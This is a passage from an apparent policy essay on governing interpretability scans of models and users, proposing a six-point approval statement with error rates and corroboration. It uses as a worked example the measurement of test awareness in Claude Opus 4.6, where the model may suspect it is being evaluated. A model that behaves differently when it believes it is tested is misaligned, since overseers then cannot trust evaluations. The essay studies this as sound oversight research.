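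Violations would be hard to detect, because users can't tell when a company runs a scan on its own computers. Regulators could require companies to log each scan and let outside evaluators check the logs, but a company could leave out the scans it wanted to hide. A rule limited to interpretability tools would also be easy to avoid, since a company with the text can ask an ordinary language model to guess the same traits. For findings about users, it makes more sense to regulate the inference, whatever software produces it.

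The rules would be easier to enforce when a company acts on a finding. If it closes an account or reports a user to the police, the user may challenge the decision, and a court or regulator can ask for the evidence. The court or regulator could then enforce a requirement for corroboration, even if nobody had noticed the scan.

### What a workable requirement would specify

A developer could write a short statement before each scan and have someone outside the research team approve it. It would cover six points.

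| Point | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Use | The question, and the decisions that the answer may affect |
| Data | Whose text the tool will process, with what permission, and who may read the output |
| Error rate | False alarms and misses on similar text, beside the results from the text alone |
| Corroboration | The independent evidence that staff need before they act |
| Retention | When staff will delete the activations and descriptions |
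| Expiry | Which changes will end the approval |

Riskier scans should face stricter requirements. For an exploratory scan of synthetic text, the developer could write "unknown" under error rate and go ahead if it treats the results as hypotheses. A scan that could lead to action against a user should not be approved if its error rate is unknown.

The developer should report error rates for individual claims, because a description can get the topic right and a name wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately. The developer should also set its thresholds before seeing any results. The study of insider-threat models found that a small choice in the analysis, made after seeing the outcome, can erase or reverse a conclusion.

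The measurement of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the requirement would work. The NLA readings are used only to compare how often they suggest, on different evaluations, that the model suspects a test. The evaluation transcripts involve no users, and the ordinary conversations came from people who had allowed training on them. Staff would need only the totals.

The evidence on the error rate is weak. The grader agreed closely with two researchers, but this shows only that it sorted the descriptions as they would have, not that the descriptions were true. The developer could therefore get approval for comparisons, such as whether a more realistic prompt lowers the readings, but not for the claim that the model suspects it is being tested in 26% of cases.

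The developer has the steering results and the realism edits as corroboration. Before changing how it trains the model, it should also have a language model read only the transcripts and look for signs of suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the interpretability tools added. Staff would delete the descriptions after grading them and keep the totals. The approval would end when the developer changed the model, the layer or the NLA.

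The requirement would make it harder to open flagged conversations and see what set off the grader, as the researchers did with the two coding sessions. They would need separate permission to do this with customers' conversations. A language model could instead sort the flagged conversations into broad categories chosen beforehand and report only the number in each. With only two flags, even a category could reveal something about a user, so the developer would have to scan more conversations or accept not knowing why the tool flagged those two.
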